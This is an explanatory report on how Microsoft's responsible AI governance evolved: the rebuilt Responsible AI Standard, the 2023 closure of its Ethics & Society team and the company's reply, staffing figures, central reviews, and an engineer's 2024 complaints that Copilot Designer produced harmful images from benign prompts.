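Microsoft added requirements for generative AI to the Standard in 2023 and further guidance in the next two years, and then rebuilt it. More than 80 employees from over 30 teams took part in the rebuilding, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026). The new Standard has a Developer Chapter for AI that Microsoft builds and a Deployer Chapter for other companies' AI applications that it uses or offers to the public. The Developer Chapter treats models, platform services and applications separately.

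Microsoft also split the requirements into core ones, which always apply, and others for particular scenarios. One set of scenario requirements covers chatbots that hold open-ended conversations and remember their users. Teams building them must take steps to prevent humanlike behavior and to help users avoid emotional entanglement. The pilot teams of 2019 had wanted more concrete rules, but concrete rules go out of date. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) explains that the scenario requirements can change as capabilities and risks do.

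Microsoft does not announce any change in who decides when it describes the revision, but its reviews have become more centralized than the 2022 text required. Between July 2025 and June 2026, nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features went through centrally managed reviews before release. ORA's program received more than 450 Sensitive Use cases in the same twelve months, a monthly rate over three times that of 2019 to 2021. In 2025 ORA also started a program to advise teams on capabilities that formal policy may not yet cover, such as AI agents that operate a computer. Ethics & Society had once filled similar gaps.

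Under the 2022 text, an ordinary product needed review only by its own division's reviewers. Central staff now see many more products before release, but it is unclear whether they can stop one. Microsoft describes the reviews both as a check that teams have dealt with the risks and as a way for teams to get guidance. The rule on Restricted Uses is more definite, because the Deployer Chapter bars any deployment in a restricted category. If ORA still defines those categories, as it did in 2022, it can rule out a deployment by adding a category that covers it.

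## The closing of Ethics & Society and where its work went

Microsoft closed Ethics & Society on March 6, 2023, less than nine months after publishing version 2 of the Responsible AI Standard in June 2022. The team peaked at roughly 30 employees in 2020, including engineers, designers and philosophers, and a reorganization in October 2022 cut it to about seven. These figures come from Platformer, which spoke to current and former employees and obtained a recording of a staff meeting. Microsoft later confirmed that the closure affected seven people. The team's size just before the reorganization is not public, so the number of people who moved to other parts of the company could be anywhere up to about 23.

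### The reorganization of October 2022

John Montgomery, Microsoft's corporate vice president of AI, explained the cut to the team in the recorded meeting. He said that Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, and Satya Nadella, the chief executive, were applying "very very high" pressure to get OpenAI's newest models and their successors to customers fast. He said much of the team would move elsewhere because of that pressure.

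One employee asked Montgomery to reconsider, saying that the team had always worried about how Microsoft affected society and that the negative effects had been significant. Montgomery said he didn't think he would, since the pressures remained the same. He added that the staff did not have his view of the situation and could probably be thankful for that.

When employees asked about the team's future, Montgomery said that it was not going away but "evolving". More of the effort would go into individual product teams, and the "central hub" would hand over its abilities and responsibilities to them. The term "hub" is confusing here because the hub Microsoft had described publicly did not include the team. He probably meant that Ethics & Society was a hub within his own organization, serving several product teams.

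Moving specialists closer to the products fits Microsoft's general preference for each division doing its own responsible AI work. But in the remarks Platformer published, Montgomery gave speed as the reason and did not argue that product teams would do this work better. The test launch of Bing Image Creator came in the same month.

The remaining members said their plans were hard to carry out with so small a team. They were trying to anticipate what could go wrong as Microsoft put OpenAI's technology into its products. About five months later, they were invited to a video call with Montgomery for a "business critical update" and learned that Microsoft was closing the team after all. The closure was part of layoffs that affected 10,000 people across the company.

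### The former employees' case

The former employees complained that no dedicated team now had the job of connecting ORA's rules to product design. They acknowledged that ORA was still writing rules and did not accuse Microsoft of giving up on responsible AI. One of them told Platformer that the closure left a "foundational gap" in the user experience and overall design of Microsoft's AI products, and that it exposed the business and human beings to risk.

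The Standard supports this argument, because it would not have required anyone to interview voice actors before Microsoft sold synthetic voices. Ethics & Society interviewed them because that was its job, and closing the team removed people who did work that the rules left optional.

Former employees also said that leaders had become less interested in long-term questions as Microsoft tried to ship AI tools before its rivals. When Microsoft relaunched its Bing search engine with AI, it told investors that every percentage point of market share taken from Google would bring in $2 billion a year. Montgomery's recorded remarks support the employees' account of the hurry, but they are weaker evidence of what senior leaders thought about long-term work, which he did not discuss directly. People who have lost their jobs may also overrate what the company lost with them, though these employees said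 that they had generally tried to support product development, not obstruct it.

### Crampton's reply

Crampton answered the criticism in a Microsoft blog post on May 1, 2023. She wrote that a "single team or a single discipline" was never going to meet the company's objectives. She said engineers, researchers and policy staff had to work together across the whole business, so Microsoft had made a senior leader responsible in each core business group and was training a large network of Champs.

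Crampton said that in the reorganization, Microsoft had moved former members of Ethics & Society into user research and design teams to give those teams specialist expertise. It had also made "critical new investments" in the team behind the Azure OpenAI Service, which lets customers build on models such as GPT-4. She said Microsoft had made the "hard decision" to wind down what remained of Ethics & Society only after these changes. According to Crampton, nearly 350 people at Microsoft now worked on responsible AI, 129 of them full time and the rest as a core part of a wider job.

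There is a good argument for this arrangement. Ethics & Society never had more than about 30 people, and it worked closely with product teams that wanted its help. A designer on a product team is there from the start, without having to be invited. Investing in the Azure OpenAI Service could also reach many products at once. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Word, Excel and other Office programs, uses models from that service, so a safeguard there can protect people a small advisory team would never have reached.

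But a designer inside a product team may have to question their own boss's launch plans. Specialists spread across many teams also lose the chance to compare what they learn, for example about voices and images. Crampton did not say how many people had moved, whether ethics was still part of their work, or what the investment in the Azure OpenAI Service had paid for. She also did not mention the pressure that Montgomery had described. Microsoft may well have both believed in the new structure and wanted to move quickly, but the affected employees had heard mainly about the need for speed.

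Crampton's main argument also misses the employees' point. They wanted a team in engineering as well as a central office, the arrangement Mira Lane had argued for in 2019. They had not asked for one team to handle all of responsible AI.

### What the headcount leaves open

Crampton's 129 full-time staff were more than four times as many people as Ethics & Society had at its peak. Microsoft's first transparency report put the total, including part-timers, at over 400 by the end of 2023, with more than half working full time. The full-time group had therefore grown by more than 70 people since May while the total had grown by fewer than 60, so some part-timers must have switched to full-time work or been replaced by people who did it full time. Crampton had promised to assign more people full time, and Microsoft did. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Boosts Responsible AI Team From 350 to 400 Personnel*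 (2024) noted that the additional members included existing employees as well as new hires.

Such a total counts lawyers, salespeople and engineers together. Microsoft said that in the second half of 2023 it added Champs in its engineering groups, and full-time staff who built central infrastructure, attacked AI systems to find their weaknesses (red teaming), or assessed whether products were ready to launch. These jobs are important, but they differ from what Ethics & Society did. A red team can find out whether an image generator will produce a violent picture, but someone has to talk to illustrators to learn what the generator might do to their income.

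The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, objected to the figures for another reason in *Who's Actually Working on Safe AI at Microsoft?* (2024). It guessed that 400 full- and part-time people amounted to about 300 full-time jobs, and compared this with an outside estimate of 7,133 AI employees at Microsoft in March 2023. On those numbers, at most 4% of the company's AI staff worked on responsible AI. This gives a sense of the group's relative size, but nobody has established what the right share would be, and the percentage doesn't show what work these people do.

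A better test is whether later products received the kind of research Ethics & Society used to do. Two case studies in the 2026 transparency report give conflicting evidence on this.

The first concerns Copilot Health, a service that answers questions using a person's health records and data from wearable devices. Microsoft had members of the public and more than 250 licensed clinicians evaluate the service's clarity, tone, helpfulness and safety. The product team brought in accessibility experts early and did user research with people from different socioeconomic backgrounds. In May 2026 Microsoft released the service only to selected adults in the United States, because those were the people it had studied. The product team did nearly everything Ethics & Society could have asked for, without that team's involvement, and the project also went through a Sensitive Uses review.

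The second case study covers MAI-Image-1 and MAI-Image-2, Microsoft's own image generators. The developers chose explicit violence, nudity and child safety as the main risks, and tested for them in several rounds. The case study does not mention artists, although Microsoft put MAI-Image-2 into Bing Image Creator, the product that had prompted Ethics & Society's 2022 memo about artists. The company may have dealt with artists' concerns separately, since it still lets them ask for limits on images associated with their names. But this kind of testing can easily miss harm to people who neither use the product nor appear in its pictures, a kind of harm Ethics & Society looked for. Microsoft chose both examples, so they may not be typical.

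### The council and the structure in 2025 and 2026

ORA, Aether and the Responsible AI Council outlived Ethics & Society. Crampton wrote that Nadella had supported the council's creation and that its joint leadership by Smith and Scott sent a "clear signal" of commitment. Montgomery had named Scott as one of the two executives behind the pressure to ship. Scott was therefore pushing for speed while helping to oversee the safeguards, which is a conflict of interest. An executive of his rank can also delay a product, which Ethics & Society never could, but Crampton gave no example of the council delaying one.

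By 2025, Microsoft had added more layers between the council and the product teams. Its *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describes the following main roles.

| Role | Place in the company | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee | Board of directors | Receives progress reports and gives guidance |
| Responsible AI Council | Top executives | Oversees company-wide progress at quarterly meetings |
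| Responsible AI corporate vice presidents | Head of each group's program | Answer for their group's compliance and sit on the council |
| Division Leads | Each division | Run the process and keep the vice president informed |
| Lead Champs and Champs | Inside divisions | Keep teams up to date and help them follow the rules |
| ORA | Central office | Defines these roles, advises on legal requirements and leads oversight, including the Sensitive Uses review |

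Microsoft described much the same structure in 2026. In both years it explained the roles and training in detail, but it did not update the 2023 staff total of 400 in its governance chapters.

Aether appears in the 2025 report as a source of scientific and engineering expertise, alongside Microsoft Research, the AI Red Team and a responsible AI engineering team. While ORA develops a policy, the engineering team builds tools and writes technical instructions, much as RAISE was supposed to do. A Sensitive Uses Panel, with specialists in human rights, social science, privacy and security, now helps with complex cases, as an Aether working group once did. Microsoft does not name Aether in the governance chapter of the 2026 report, which may only mean that the committee no longer has a formal role in the process.

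ORA's Sensitive Uses and Emerging Technologies team is probably the closest thing to a successor to Ethics & Society. Its members include user researchers and social scientists as well as engineers and lawyers, and it offers product teams "hands-on counseling". Unlike Ethics & Society, it can also impose requirements.

One product it reviewed was Smart Impression, which drafts the summary section of a radiologist's report. The review identified a risk that the draft would not match the radiologist's findings. Practicing radiologists helped evaluate each version, and the product team added safeguards in line with ORA's requirements. Smart Impression stays off until the radiologist activates it, and a draft can enter a patient's record only after the radiologist has reviewed and approved it.

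Between 2019 and June 2026, the Sensitive Uses team handled more than 1,900 cases, about 1,000 of them after the end of 2023. But a product has to meet one of the Sensitive Uses criteria to get this kind of help, and an image generator that undercuts illustrators might not. Other generative AI products go through the central pre-release reviews, where employees answer a few factual questions about their product and an automated system directs them to the relevant requirements. This makes a team less dependent on its own sense of what is risky, but the team still needs someone with the time to find out whom the product could hurt.

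### Copilot Designer and reports to ORA

Shane Jones, a principal software engineering lead at Microsoft, used ORA's reporting channel. He had been testing Copilot Designer, an image generator that ran on OpenAI's DALL-E 3, on his own initiative. He described the results to a committee of Microsoft's board in *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns* (Jones, 2024) on March 6, 2024, exactly a year after Ethics & Society closed.

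Jones wrote that the tool added harmful content to harmless requests. When he typed only "car accident", one of the pictures showed a woman in her underwear kneeling in front of the car. The tool also produced realistic images of teenagers with assault rifles when he asked for them. He sent the committee an archive of more than 200 examples. OpenAI had publicly warned in October 2023 that DALL-E 3 could produce suggestive images, especially of women, from innocent prompts.

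By his account, he tried nearly every route open to him:

- In early December 2023 he reported a way around DALL-E 3's safeguards, and Microsoft told him to take it to OpenAI himself.
- On December 14 he published an open letter urging OpenAI's board to suspend the model. His manager told him that Microsoft's legal department wanted it deleted. He complied, and says he never got an explanation.
- He sent images to ORA, met the senior managers responsible for Copilot Designer, and wrote an internal post that drew more than 70,000 views.
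- He asked Microsoft to withdraw the product until it was safer. When that failed, he asked for warnings and for a change in the Android app's rating from "E for Everyone" to "Mature 17+".

None of this got the product withdrawn or a suitable warning added, so he also wrote to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. Fortune (2024) reported that the agency confirmed receiving his letter but declined to comment further.

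Jones described ORA's reporting channel as an email address that reached five employees. He said that people who wrote to it got no tracking number and that he knew of no deadline for a reply. A senior leader for Copilot Designer told him that reports to ORA about the product did not reach its team. If that was right, ORA and the engineers lacked the exchange that Lane had thought essential to both.

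Microsoft pointed to its "robust internal reporting channels" for investigating and fixing such problems, according to The Durango Herald. Jones quoted the same phrase in his letter and called the processes "confusing, inconsistent, and immature".

This is one employee's account, and he heard the claim about ORA's reports secondhand. It does not show that Ethics & Society would have achieved more, given what happened with the team's own memo on an image generator. But Jones was describing a fault in the arrangement Microsoft had defended ten months earlier, because having hundreds of people work on responsible AI is of limited use if a warning to one group does not reach another.

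Some of Microsoft's later statements seem to contradict Jones. In the 2025 report, Microsoft said that every AI incident in 2024 had involved malicious use and none had arisen from benign use, but "car accident" is a benign prompt. Microsoft counts a report as an incident only after its experts decide that it warrants a formal response, though, so it could have received Jones's images and not counted them.

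An outside test gives a rough idea of how well the safeguards worked on a different problem. NewsGuard, which rates news sources, tried to make Microsoft Designer illustrate false stories about politics and world affairs. Of the 275 resulting images, 33 (12%) were problematic. Microsoft then improved the safeguards, reran the prompts that had produced them and reported a rate of 3.6%. If that is a share of all 275 images, about ten of the 33 failures remained. Because Microsoft reused NewsGuard's prompts, the result is weak evidence of how the tool would have handled new ones.

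Microsoft has since paid more attention to the kind of fault Jones found. While testing MAI-Image-1, its developers noticed that a prompt such as "people jumping on a trampoline" could produce images of children the user had not mentioned. They made the filter stricter and accepted that it would also block some harmless pictures. In 2025, Microsoft wrote incident response plans for 13 topics, and it later revised its whistleblower policy to cover concerns about AI. It did not connect either change with Jones, or say whether a report to ORA now reaches the team that built the product.
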